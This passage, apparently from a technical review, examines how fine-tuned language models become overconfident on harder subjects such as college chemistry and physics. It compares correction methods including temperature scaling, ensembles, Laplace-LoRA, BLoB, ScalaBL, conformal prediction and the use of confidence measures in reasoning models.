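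At 14 billion weights, accuracy in biology is 14 to 21 points higher than in the other four subjects, with standard errors of about 6 points. ECE in biology is clearly lower than in physics and probably lower than in chemistry and mathematics. The other four subjects can't be ranked. Computer science and physics differ the most, by 7.5 points of accuracy and 9.1 points of ECE, but the standard errors are about 6.5 points, so a new set of questions could reverse their order.

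Biology's ECE of 10.4 is close to what a calibrated model could get by chance on a test this small. Its NLL is better evidence of overconfidence, because temperature scaling cut it from 0.56 to 0.30 without changing any answers.

### The same pattern in other models

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy instead of OpenBookQA. The model had 92.8% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.5 points on ARC-Easy. Its accuracy was 79.8% on ARC-Challenge, with an ECE of 18.3 points, and 72.1% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, with an ECE of 25.4 points. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so it was at most 99.3%, 98.1% and 97.5% on the three sets. From ARC-Easy to CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell by almost 21 points, while confidence seems to have fallen by about 2.

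Fine-tuning the model on ARC-Challenge's own questions gave 81.3% accuracy and an ECE of 17.2 points on that set, barely better than training on ARC-Easy. So most of the poor calibration on ARC-Challenge comes from how many questions the model gets wrong, and very little comes from training on a different set.

Wang and colleagues report similar figures for Llama3-8B trained on OpenBookQA. Its accuracy ranged from 84.8% on OpenBookQA to 73.5% on the MMLU psychology questions, and its ECE ranged from 11.2 to 23.4 points. Accuracy and ECE added up to between 96.0% and 97.6% on all seven test sets, so mean confidence may not have changed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the sum was between 98.1% and 99.4%.

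Confidence fell further in the Qwen3 tests on chemistry, mathematics and physics, possibly because calculation questions look less like OpenBookQA than psychology or business questions do. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different models and training settings.

### Why confidence doesn't fall

Fine-tuning minimises the NLL on the training questions, so it rewards extra confidence even on questions the model already answers correctly. Raising the probability of the correct letter from 90% to 99% lowers the loss on that question from 0.105 to 0.010.

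One way to gain that confidence is to scale up all the option scores. Suppose an easy training question has scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0, which put 87% on the correct option. Tripling the scores raises this to 99.96% and almost eliminates the loss. Now suppose a chemistry question has scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, which give a confidence of 43%. If the adapter triples those too, confidence rises to 76%, even though the answer is the same and no more likely to be right.

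Wrong answers on training questions would normally limit how large the scores grow, because larger scores greatly increase the loss from confident errors. But Samplawski and colleagues' models see each training question about four times, and a model that gets 95% of the held-out questions right presumably gets even more of the training questions right by the end, leaving few errors to limit the scores. The training set also has no college chemistry questions, so training doesn't penalise overconfidence in that subject.

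Xie and colleagues tracked accuracy and calibration during fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, Llama3-8B's ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. In a closer analysis of an image classifier, they divided the images by whether an early version had high or low confidence in its predictions. With further training, confidence on the low-confidence images rose until it nearly matched confidence on the others, mostly erasing a distinction that the early version had made correctly.

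Wang and colleagues compared training on "known" questions, which the original model could already answer, with training on "unknown" ones, and found that the known questions made calibration worse. They also damaged discrimination. After training on known questions, the model's average confidence was above 85% on both its right and wrong answers. After 600 steps, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions. The effect on ECE appeared in four models, and also when Wang and colleagues updated all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA.

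Known questions may not explain the whole difference. A capable model also fails questions that are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys, so the unknown set would include some of these. Training on them would keep confidence low, a much less interesting explanation. Checking the answer keys for a sample of unknown questions would show how much this matters.

The effect of known questions could also explain why Qwen3-14B's confidence falls so little in chemistry. A larger model can answer more of OpenBookQA before training, so more of its training questions are known. Samplawski and colleagues don't report the share of known questions for each model size, so this is a conjecture.

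Some of the overconfidence may also predate the fine-tuning. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that as instruction-tuned models (those already trained to follow requests) get larger, the probabilities they give their answers often approach 1. Results for the original Qwen3 models on the five MMLU subjects would be needed to separate the two causes.

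An older explanation is that the models have too many adjustable weights. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* to explain the severe miscalibration they found on both kinds of data. LoRA doesn't remove the excess, since the Llama-2-7B adapter has about 900 weights for every OpenBookQA training question. But when Samplawski and colleagues varied the adapter's rank, and with it the number of weights, the results changed little. So within the range they tried, the number of adapter weights doesn't seem to be the main cause.

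### The hard-easy effect

People show a similar pattern, now called the hard-easy effect. They are overconfident on hard tests and tend to be underconfident on easy ones, as the psychologists Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described in 1977.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They asked each model to state a probability for its answer, instead of reading the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. Across all question sets, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%. All but the smallest were underconfident on SciQ, a set of fairly easy science questions.

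Part of the effect needs no psychological explanation. Suppose a model is 70% confident in every answer, and half of the questions come from an easy test on which it scores 90% and half from a hard test on which it scores 50%. The model is perfectly calibrated across the two tests combined, but underconfident by 20 points on the easy test and overconfident by 20 points on the hard one. The same pattern appears, to a smaller degree, whenever confidence only partly follows difficulty. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation of the human results, citing a 1994 argument by Erev and colleagues that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence.

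Chance adds to the hard-easy effect when the same answers determine both a test's difficulty and the confidence gap. If a model has bad luck on 75 chemistry questions and scores 5 points below its true accuracy, chemistry looks 5 points harder and the model looks 5 points more overconfident. Small subject tests will therefore show some hard-easy effect even if none exists. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by almost five standard errors in chemistry, so bad luck can't account for much of its confidence gap there.

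To avoid this problem, Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval, whose difficulty doesn't depend on the models' answers. The model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. It is easy to predict an 80-year-old man's age at death to within 20 years, but hard to predict anyone's to within one year. On the one-year questions, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, compared with an actual figure of 9.6%. On easier questions they tended to be underconfident.

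The researchers measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it does not change with difficulty at all. The slopes ranged from 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 to almost 1 for Claude 3 Haiku, which gave much the same confidence however hard the question was. Such large differences between models on the same questions would be surprising if the effect were purely a statistical artefact of comparing easy and hard tests. They suggest that models differ a good deal in how well they identify hard questions.

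The same slope can be roughly estimated for the fine-tuned models, assuming that every bin is overconfident. Between OpenBookQA and chemistry, Qwen3-14B's gap grew by 19.8 points as accuracy fell by 25.9, a slope of 0.76. For Qwen3-0.6B, the slope was 0.24.

The hard-easy effect doesn't fully explain the overconfidence of fine-tuned models, because they are overconfident on easy questions too. On SciQ, most of Michael and colleagues' models were underconfident. Xie and colleagues' Llama3-8B, fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, got 7.6% of the SciQ questions wrong and had an ECE of 6.7 points, about what a model with that error rate would have if it were almost always 99% confident. The two studies measured confidence differently, so the comparison isn't exact. Imperfect tracking of difficulty can explain why the gap between confidence and accuracy widens on harder subjects, but the overconfidence on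 easy questions has to come from something else, and training is the obvious candidate.

Two other studies suggest that confidence is also less informative on hard material. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam. The models could identify the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared answer probability with correctness on many datasets and found a weaker link where accuracy was low. A chemist who uses a model's confidence to choose which answers to check may therefore get the least help in the subjects where the model makes the most mistakes.

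### Predicting scores on harder subjects

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, accuracy on OpenBookQA predicts accuracy in each MMLU subject well, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.99 across the five model sizes. Expected calibration error (ECE) on OpenBookQA is a much less consistent predictor of ECE in those subjects, with a correlation of 0.91 for biology, 0.55 for chemistry and about zero for mathematics. As model size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion weights, ECE on OpenBookQA more than halved, while ECE in physics rose from 25.6 to 27.4 points. Each correlation is based on only five models, so the exact values are unreliable, but the difference between accuracy and calibration is clear.

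Earlier research on image classifiers found something similar. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues reported that a classifier's accuracy on familiar images largely predicts its accuracy on images that differ from its training data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) found that models trained only on images fall along one line and models trained on both images and text along another, so two models with the same accuracy on familiar images can have different accuracies on unfamiliar ones.

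Earlier results on calibration were less encouraging. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of correcting confidence and found that the best method on familiar data was usually not the best under a shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the newest and most accurate image models of the time stayed well calibrated even under severe shifts, but the Qwen3 results give little support for expecting the same of fine-tuned language models. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that one choice of training loss gave the best calibration under shift, before any correction, on six of eight datasets, but often worsened calibration on the original data.

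The same trade-off appears among the nine fine-tuning methods that Samplawski and colleagues tried on Qwen3-14B. The Laplace method had the worst ECE on OpenBookQA, at 15.2 points, and the best in chemistry, at 13.6. Its error rate on OpenBookQA was only 5.3%, so most of its ECE there must have come from underconfidence. Its lower confidence worsened calibration on the easy questions but improved it on the hard ones. Anyone choosing a method by its ECE on OpenBookQA would have rejected Laplace. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a correction that worked well on familiar data did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when the researchers applied it to mathematics.

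Even the strong correlation for accuracy may partly reflect the fact that larger models are better at nearly everything. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, removed this influence by following individual models during fine-tuning. They trained the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested each saved version on seven unfamiliar datasets. Depending on the model, versions that did better than expected on one dataset, given their accuracy on familiar questions, sometimes did better than expected on another and sometimes did worse. One model with 30 billion weights scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7%, no better than guessing, on another. The study used at most 128 training examples and no science exams, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model's accuracy in physics predicts its accuracy in chemistry.

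The best predictor of ECE in a new subject seems to be accuracy in that subject. If a model's confidence barely changes between subjects, its ECE will be close to its usual confidence minus its new accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama3-8B's confidence on OpenBookQA was about 96.0% and its accuracy on psychology questions was 73.5%, which gives an estimate of 22.5 points. The measured ECE was 23.4. The estimate is within 1.6 points of the measured ECE for all six of their unfamiliar test sets.

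The estimate is too high for models whose confidence falls. For chemistry, it gives 30.5 points for Qwen3-14B, compared with a measured 24.4, and 44.4 points for Qwen3-0.6B, compared with a measured 26.5. It is most useful for reading papers that give a model's ECE on OpenBookQA but only its accuracy on harder subjects. A tester who has marked questions from the new subject can record mean confidence directly without extra work.

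## Correcting overconfidence, and whether the correction survives the shift

A tester can correct an overconfident model by shrinking its option scores, or by averaging the predictions of several versions of its adapter. Both usually work well on questions like the training questions. They also help on college chemistry and physics, but often leave a good part of the overconfidence in place.

### Temperature scaling

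In temperature scaling, the tester divides every option score by one number, the temperature T, before turning the scores into probabilities. With scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0, a model is 83% confident in option A. Dividing by 2 gives 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and

p(A) = e² / (e² + e¹ + e^0.5 + e⁰) = 7.39 / 12.76 = 0.58

A still has the highest score, so accuracy can't change. The tester chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on questions the adapter did not train on, such as OpenBookQA's 500 validation questions.

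A temperature T fitted to school science will usually be too low for college chemistry. For a rough estimate of the difference, suppose Qwen3-14B gave every answer its highest possible mean confidence and split the rest evenly over the other options. On OpenBookQA, 99.2% confidence means that the top score leads the others by 5.92. Matching the model's accuracy of 94.6% requires a lead of 3.96, so T should be 5.92/3.96, or about 1.5. In chemistry, 93.1% confidence means a lead of 3.70, and matching 68.7% accuracy requires a lead of 1.88, so T should be about 2.0. Dividing the chemistry scores by 1.5 leaves the model about 80% confident, still 11 points above its accuracy. Samplawski and colleagues measured an ECE of 13.7 points in chemistry after temperature scaling, down from 24.4.

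### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of adapters trained separately with different random seeds. The tester runs the question through each adapter and averages the probabilities. Suppose three adapters assign 97%, 96% and 98% to option A on a familiar question. The average is 97%, close to what each adapter gave alone. If they assign 95%, 90% and 25% to A on an unfamiliar question, the average is 70%.

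Temperature scaling would have lowered confidence on both questions. Averaging lowers it only where the adapters disagree, which is the main reason to expect it to hold up better on new subjects. This depends on the adapters disagreeing when they are wrong, but they are all added to the same original model. If that model gives a high probability to a wrong answer in chemistry, the adapters probably will too.

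Ensembles take a lot of compute because each member needs its own training run and its own pass through the model. Yang and colleagues used three adapters, and Samplawski and colleagues used ten. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less compute, using one adapter and ten passes that each switch off a random tenth of the adapter's inputs. It barely helped Qwen3-14B, whose chemistry ECE fell from 24.4 to 23.2.

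### Laplace-LoRA

A Bayesian adapter also averages over many sets of weights, but it draws them from a probability distribution. Bayesian methods differ in how they find that distribution.

Laplace-LoRA starts from one ordinary trained adapter and estimates how far each weight could move before the model fitted the training questions noticeably worse. For a single weight, the variance of the distribution is

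variance = 1 / (F + λ)

where F measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weight moves, and λ limits the spread where the data have little effect. With λ = 1, a weight with F = 99 gets a standard deviation of 0.1, and one with F = 3 gets 0.5. The full calculation includes correlations between weights, which would need a matrix with millions of rows and columns, so Yang and colleagues approximate it layer by layer.

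The next step is to estimate how uncertain the option scores are, draw random scores from that range of uncertainty and average the resulting probabilities. Suppose the first of two options leads by 4, which gives 98% confidence. If the lead could equally well be 0 or 8, the two confidences are 50% and almost 100%, and the average is 75%.

The tester can choose λ using only the training questions, which helps when marked questions are scarce. The method's memory requirements are less clear. Yang and colleagues report that it needs 1% to 5% more memory than ordinary fine-tuning, but Samplawski and colleagues (2025) could not run it on Qwen2.5-32B with 80 gigabytes of memory, even one question at a time. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first covers only fine-tuning and preparing the distribution. Each prediction afterwards needs backpropagation, a calculation normally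 used in training that traces how every adapter weight affects the scores.

### BLoB and ScalaBL

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, learn the distribution during fine-tuning. A LoRA adapter is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. BLoB leaves B as ordinary numbers and gives each entry of A a mean m and a standard deviation s. Each training step draws random values for A, measures the NLL on a few questions, and adjusts B, the means and the standard deviations together. The loss also includes a penalty, which for one entry is, apart from a constant,

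(m² + s²) / (2σ²) − ln s

where σ is a spread fixed in advance. With no data, the penalty would push s to σ. The training questions push it down wherever random changes in the weight would spoil the answers. At test time the tester draws ten sets of weights and averages ten predictions.

ScalaBL, from Samplawski and colleagues, puts r extra numbers between the two matrices, where r is the adapter's rank, and makes only those random. With r = 8, each adapted matrix needs eight means and eight standard deviations. Qwen2.5-7B has 57 adapted matrices, so ScalaBL adds 57 × 16 = 912 numbers to the adapter, compared with about 1.6 million for BLoB.

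That ratio of 1,792 to 1 makes little difference to total memory use. At four bytes each, BLoB's extra numbers take about 6.5 megabytes, while the original model's 7 billion weights take roughly 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. In their 2026 tests, Samplawski and colleagues found almost the same peak memory for nearly every method except Laplace. Both BLoB and ScalaBL still need ten passes per answer, which is a bigger drawback than the extra memory.

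### Adding noise to a finished adapter

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* describes TFB, a method that adds random noise to the weights of a finished adapter. One number sets the amount of noise in every layer. A binary search finds the largest amount that changes the NLL on a set of familiar questions by no more than 0.3%. These can be the training questions, so the method needs no others. On OpenBookQA the search took 1,238 seconds, less than half as long as the fine-tuning.

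Using the training questions could also restrict the search too much. A model that has learned those questions almost perfectly has an NLL close to zero, so a tolerance of 0.3% of that value allows very little change. The paper suggests a larger tolerance for overfitted adapters but leaves the choice to the user.

The next table lists what each method needs.

| Method | Marked questions kept out of training | Work before use | Passes per answer | Added to the adapter |
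|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Usually several hundred | Fitting one number | 1 | One number |
| Ensemble | None | Training 3 to 10 adapters | 3 to 10 | 2 to 9 further adapters |
| Laplace-LoRA | None needed | Measuring curvature on the training questions | 1, plus backpropagation | Curvature estimates, with high memory use on large models |
| BLoB | None | Training that takes 8% to 21% longer | 10 | About 40% more numbers |
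| ScalaBL | None | Training with random weights | 10 | 912 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B |
| TFB | None | Searching for a noise level | 10 | One noise level |

All of these correct the probabilities of answer letters. Training a reasoning model to state its confidence in words is a separate approach.

### Results in chemistry and physics

The chemistry results below come from models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, and ECE is given in percentage points. The Llama-2 figures are from Wang and colleagues, the Llama-3.1 figures from the paper that introduced TFB, the Qwen2.5 figures from the ScalaBL paper, and the Qwen3 figures from *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*.

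| Model | Plain | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Laplace | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.7 | – | 12.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 | – | 18.9 | 14.5 | 16.7 | – | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | – | 19.5 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 16.9 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.2 | 11.6 | 16.4 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 11.2 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.4 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 13.6 | 22.5 | 14.1 | 17.8 |

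Every method in the table lowered ECE for every model, so the corrections carry over to some extent. But with 75 to 100 questions, a difference of a few points isn't enough to rank one method above another. On Qwen3-14B, temperature scaling, Laplace and ScalaBL are within half a point of each other, and all three are close to the ECE of 13 or 14 points that a perfectly calibrated model could get by chance on a test this size.

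NLL separates the methods better. Qwen3-14B's chemistry NLL was 1.48 after plain fine-tuning, above the 1.39 expected from guessing. Temperature scaling cut it to 0.73, Laplace and the ensemble to 0.74, and ScalaBL to 0.75, but with BLoB it was still 1.08.

BLoB's results are the least consistent. It more than halved chemistry ECE on Llama-2-7B but reduced it by only 2 points on Qwen3-14B, where the improvement in physics was also small (27.4 to 21.9). Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, and the original BLoB experiments used Llama-2-7B. Those settings may allow too little randomness in Qwen3-14B, which would explain the difference, but this is a guess.

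How much TFB improves calibration depends on the adapter it starts from. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut chemistry ECE by 18 points for a plain adapter, but by only 7.6 points (from 34.8 to 27.2) for one trained with weight decay, a small penalty on large weights.

On Llama-2, BLoB's benefit comes partly from averaging ten passes. When Wang and colleagues used only the mean weights, with a single pass, chemistry ECE was 15.1 points. Training with random weights therefore accounts for 6.7 points of the 12-point reduction, and averaging accounts for the other 5.3. Someone who can't run ten passes per answer would still get more than half of the improvement.

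In physics, BLoB cut Llama-2-7B's ECE from 29.6 to 18.3 points, but accuracy was only 28% to 33% for every method. With about 100 four-option questions, that is within two standard errors of guessing. A model that is guessing should give each option 25%. Mean confidence can be at most the sum of accuracy and ECE, which was 58% before the correction and 50% after it, so BLoB may have moved the model only about a quarter of the way to 25%. Its physics NLL of 1.46 was still worse than it would have been with 25% on every option.

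Yang and colleagues found similar results in other subjects. Laplace-LoRA lowered Llama-2-7B's ECE from 34.2 to 15.8 points in computer science and from 35.2 to 24.7 in law. The corrected model's NLL was 1.35 in computer science, 1.50 in health, 1.58 in engineering and 1.74 in law. Giving each option 25% would have produced a better NLL in health, engineering and law.

### When the correction goes too far

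On OpenBookQA, Qwen3-14B with Laplace had 94.7% accuracy and an ECE of 15.2 points. Most of that ECE came from underconfidence, because overconfidence can contribute at most 5.3 points, the model's error rate. The model's mean confidence was therefore at most about 90%.

Let O be the part of ECE from overconfident bins and U the part from underconfident ones, so that O + U = 15.2. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so O can't exceed the error rate of 5.3 points. U is therefore at least 15.2 − 5.3 = 9.9 points. Mean confidence equals accuracy + O − U, which is at most

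94.7 + 5.3 − 9.9 = 90.1%

If every bin was underconfident, mean confidence was only 79.5%.

Training and testing on ARC-Easy gave a more extreme result. The model answered 97.2% of the questions correctly with an ECE of 40.8 points, and by the same reasoning its mean confidence was at most 62%. A chemist who checked every answer below 90% confidence would have checked many correct ones.

With Laplace, ECE on ARC-Easy grew with model size, from 5.0 points for Qwen3-0.6B to 40.8 for Qwen3-14B, while accuracy rose from 81% to 97%. Yang and colleagues reported 5.4 points for Llama-2-7B on the same dataset, but Wang and colleagues got 33.3 when they reran the method on that model using the same settings for every dataset. Laplace seems to need tuning for each dataset, which offsets some of the convenience of not needing held-out questions.

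Laplace's good results on hard subjects may reflect lower confidence everywhere, which makes a model look good on hard questions and bad on easy ones even if it is no better at telling the two apart. With Qwen3-14B, Laplace's ECE was between 13.6 and 15.9 points on OpenBookQA and all five MMLU subjects. In chemistry, the low confidence did not hurt Laplace's NLL, which was about the same as temperature scaling's. In biology, where the model was right more often, Laplace's NLL was 0.39, compared with 0.30 for temperature scaling.

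### Do Bayesian adapters beat temperature scaling?

Yang and colleagues compared Laplace-LoRA with temperature scaling in 2023, using a fifth of the training questions to fit both. On test questions from the same sources, Laplace-LoRA had a slightly lower NLL than temperature scaling on all six datasets and a lower ECE on five. On OpenBookQA, for example, plain fine-tuning had an ECE of 9.8 points, temperature scaling 7.2 and Laplace-LoRA 3.5. They still called temperature scaling "very competitive".

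The papers that introduced BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB left temperature scaling out of their main comparisons. When Samplawski and colleagues included it in 2026, they concluded that collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature would probably be simpler for someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier. Most of them had also worked on ScalaBL, so they had no obvious reason to favour temperature scaling.

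Their results on harder subjects support this conclusion, most clearly against BLoB. Across five model sizes and five MMLU subjects, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than BLoB in 21 of 25 comparisons. Its ECE was lower than ScalaBL's in 15, higher in nine and equal in one. The comparisons aren't independent, because every model size answers the same few hundred questions. On NLL, ScalaBL did better than temperature scaling in seven of the ten comparisons with the two smallest models, but worse in 12 of the 15 with the three largest.

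In these tests, averaging over sets of weights showed little advantage over a fixed temperature on unfamiliar subjects, although in theory it should adjust confidence to the subject in a way that a fixed temperature can't. This may be because sets of weights drawn from a narrow distribution around one solution mostly give the same answers, including on questions they get wrong.

Samplawski and colleagues think the case for Bayesian adapters is strongest when training data are scarce and the original model knows little about the task. Their Winogrande results for Qwen3-14B are relevant to the first condition.

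| Training questions | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, BLoB | ECE, ScalaBL | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, BLoB | NLL, ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 640 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 2,558 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10,234 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The Bayesian adapters have their biggest advantage over plain fine-tuning on the small sets. They do no better than temperature scaling on the smallest set, and their clearest advantage over it is at 2,558 questions.

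But the comparison favours temperature scaling. In the first row, the temperature was fitted on the Winogrande validation set, which has 30,164 labelled questions, almost 190 times as many as the 160 used to train the adapter. Anyone with that many labelled questions would train on more than 160 of them. A fairer test would give each method the same total, for instance by splitting 160 questions into 120 for training and 40 for fitting the temperature. Bayesian adapters would probably look better in such a test.

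After temperature scaling, ECE on the 1,267 test questions is 12.4 points, far more than chance would produce. The temperature itself has almost no sampling error, because it is one number fitted to 30,164 questions. Either the validation questions are easier than the test questions, or a single temperature can't correct this model.

The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is more favourable to Bayesian adapters. On the MathVerse diagram problems, the 8-billion-weight model reached 51.3% accuracy with plain fine-tuning, 56.9% with BLoB and 58.4% with ScalaBL. Temperature scaling can't raise accuracy because it doesn't change the model's answers, but it had a lower ECE (9.7 points) than BLoB (17.1) or ScalaBL (15.3).

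Samplawski and colleagues also tested active learning. They trained an adapter on ten labelled questions from SymbolicRegressionQA, added the ten questions the model was most uncertain about, and repeated the process. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace ended up with a better NLL than plain fine-tuning, and ScalaBL did especially well. The selection rule could explain some of the difference, because the team chose questions differently for the two groups. For the Bayesian adapters, it picked questions on which predictions from different sampled weights differed most, and for the others it picked those with the most evenly spread probabilities.

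### Errors in the published tables

Some entries in these papers look like copying mistakes. In the OOD results from Yang and colleagues, the ensemble has 68.0% accuracy on OpenBookQA, an ECE of 24.7 points and an NLL of 2.46. These figures and their standard deviations are identical to its results on Winogrande-small in the paper's first table. For OpenBookQA, the first table gives 79.3%, 13.3 and 0.87, which are much closer to the other methods' results and are probably correct.

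The wrong entry would mislead anyone measuring the effect of the shift, because it makes the ensemble seem far better calibrated on ARC-Easy, where its ECE is 13.4, than on the questions it trained for. Its calibration is about the same on both sets when the correct entry is used.

The two main tables in Wang and colleagues' BLoB paper also give different OpenBookQA results for the same methods. In the first, plain fine-tuning with weight decay has an ECE of 13.26 and an NLL of 0.75, and the ensemble has 15.34 and 1.06. The second table swaps these figures between the two methods. Monte Carlo dropout has an ECE of 13.10 in one table and 14.45 in the other.

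The second version of the ensemble's results is more plausible. An ensemble's NLL can't be higher than the average NLL of its members, so the ensemble could score 1.06 only if its members were, on average, much worse than the plain adapter, which scored 0.73. This isn't conclusive, because the ensemble also did surprisingly badly on another dataset in the first table. BLoB's rows match in both tables, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between BLoB and plain fine-tuning without weight decay.

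A smaller discrepancy appears in the Qwen2.5-7B results from Samplawski and colleagues, where two methods, BLoB and ScalaBL, may have been tested on 96 chemistry questions instead of 100. BLoB's chemistry accuracy, averaged over eight training runs, was 54.69%. With 100 questions per run, the nearest possible averages are 54.63% and 54.75%, but with 96 questions, 420 right answers out of 768 give 54.69%. ScalaBL's 52.60% also fits 96 questions, while most of the other methods' scores fit only 100. A model with 53 right out of 100 could score anywhere from 51.0% to 55.2% if four questions were left out, so the missing questions could account for all of BLoB's 1.7-point lead over plain fine-tuning.

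### Moving a confidence threshold to a new subject

Instead of correcting the probabilities, a tester can accept only answers above a confidence threshold, as Salem and colleagues did with their 10% error limit. This works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities than right ones.

This procedure fails for Qwen3-14B when the subject changes. The model gets only 5.4% of OpenBookQA questions wrong, so a threshold chosen there can accept every answer and still meet the 10% limit. In chemistry, accepting every answer gives an error rate of 31.3%, three times the limit. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change the model's answers or its error rate.

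The limit can also fail under a smaller change. It held in only 53% or 69% of Salem and colleagues' trials with a harder mix of ARC questions.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of options instead of a single answer, and guarantees that the set will contain the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Suppose a tester has 19 marked questions and wants 90% coverage. The tester records the probability the model gave the correct option on each question and uses the second-lowest value as the threshold. For a new question, the set contains every option whose probability is at or above that threshold.

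With a threshold of 0.15, a question whose options have probabilities of 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02 gets a set with one option. A question with 0.45, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.08 gets a set with three, which shows the user that the model hasn't narrowed the answer down much.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new question comes from the same source as the 19 others, the probability the model gives its correct option is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The set misses the right answer only if that probability has one of the two lowest ranks, which happens 2 times in 20. The argument holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, but it doesn't hold if the new question comes from a harder exam.

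Qwen3-14B's published results put an upper limit on coverage after the shift. If every bin is overconfident, the model's mean confidence on OpenBookQA is 99.2%, so at most 1.6% of its answers can have less than 50% confidence. It gets 94.6% right, so the correct option has a probability of at least 50% on 93% or more of the questions. A threshold set on OpenBookQA for 90% coverage would therefore be at least 50%. Apart from exact ties, two options can't both reach that threshold, so each set would contain at most one option, and coverage on any subject couldn't exceed accuracy. Accuracy is 68.7% in chemistry and 66.5% in physics, compared with the 90% coverage target.

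The straightforward remedy is to choose the threshold with marked questions from the new subject, and fairly few are needed. Even when all the questions come from one source, a threshold's coverage depends on which questions the tester happened to mark. For a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 6 points with 20 marked questions and 3 points with 100. The tester could also use the same questions to refit the temperature. With 50 chemistry questions, the confidence gap has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is small enough to detect the 24-point gap left by plain fine-tuning but too large to measure precisely the gap of about 11 points that remains after scaling on OpenBookQA.

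## Reasoning models on graduate-level questions

Most leading models now write out their reasoning, often at great length, before they answer. These reasoning models do far better than older ones on graduate-level questions such as those in GPQA, but the probability of the answer letter no longer measures their confidence, because the reasoning has already determined the letter before the model writes it.

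### Why the letter's probability stops being useful

Take the physics question about two wires, where the right answer is 2.4 volts. Suppose a model's working leads to 2.4 volts in seven attempts out of ten, and to 4.5 volts, halfway between 8 and 1, in the other three. Whichever value it reaches, it then writes the matching letter with about 99% probability. A tester who reads off that probability sees 99% on right and wrong attempts alike. The number the tester wants is

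p(answer | question) = sum over possible workings of p(working | question) × p(answer | question, working)

which is about 70% for 2.4 volts. A single attempt supplies only the last factor, and only for one working.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason using mathematics problems, then measured its accuracy and calibration on GPQA's 448 questions. The model got 48% right. The probabilities of its answer tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 48 points, so its mean confidence may have been as high as 96%. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.45, no better than the 0.5 expected from random confidence.

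### Confidence stated in words

The simplest replacement is to ask the model how confident it is. With the standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, the model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. This adds only a few tokens to each response, and it works for commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available.

The confidence that models state is usually too high, and better prompt wording doesn't help much. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* tested ten prompts written by two leading models, and expected calibration error (ECE) ranged only from 19.5 to 22.7 points. With the best prompt, stated confidence had an average ECE of 40 points on three question-answering sets, including the science set SciQ.

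### Agreement among repeated answers

A tester can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. If seven of ten attempts end in C, the confidence in C is 70%. This share estimates the sum in the formula above, because each attempt samples a different working.

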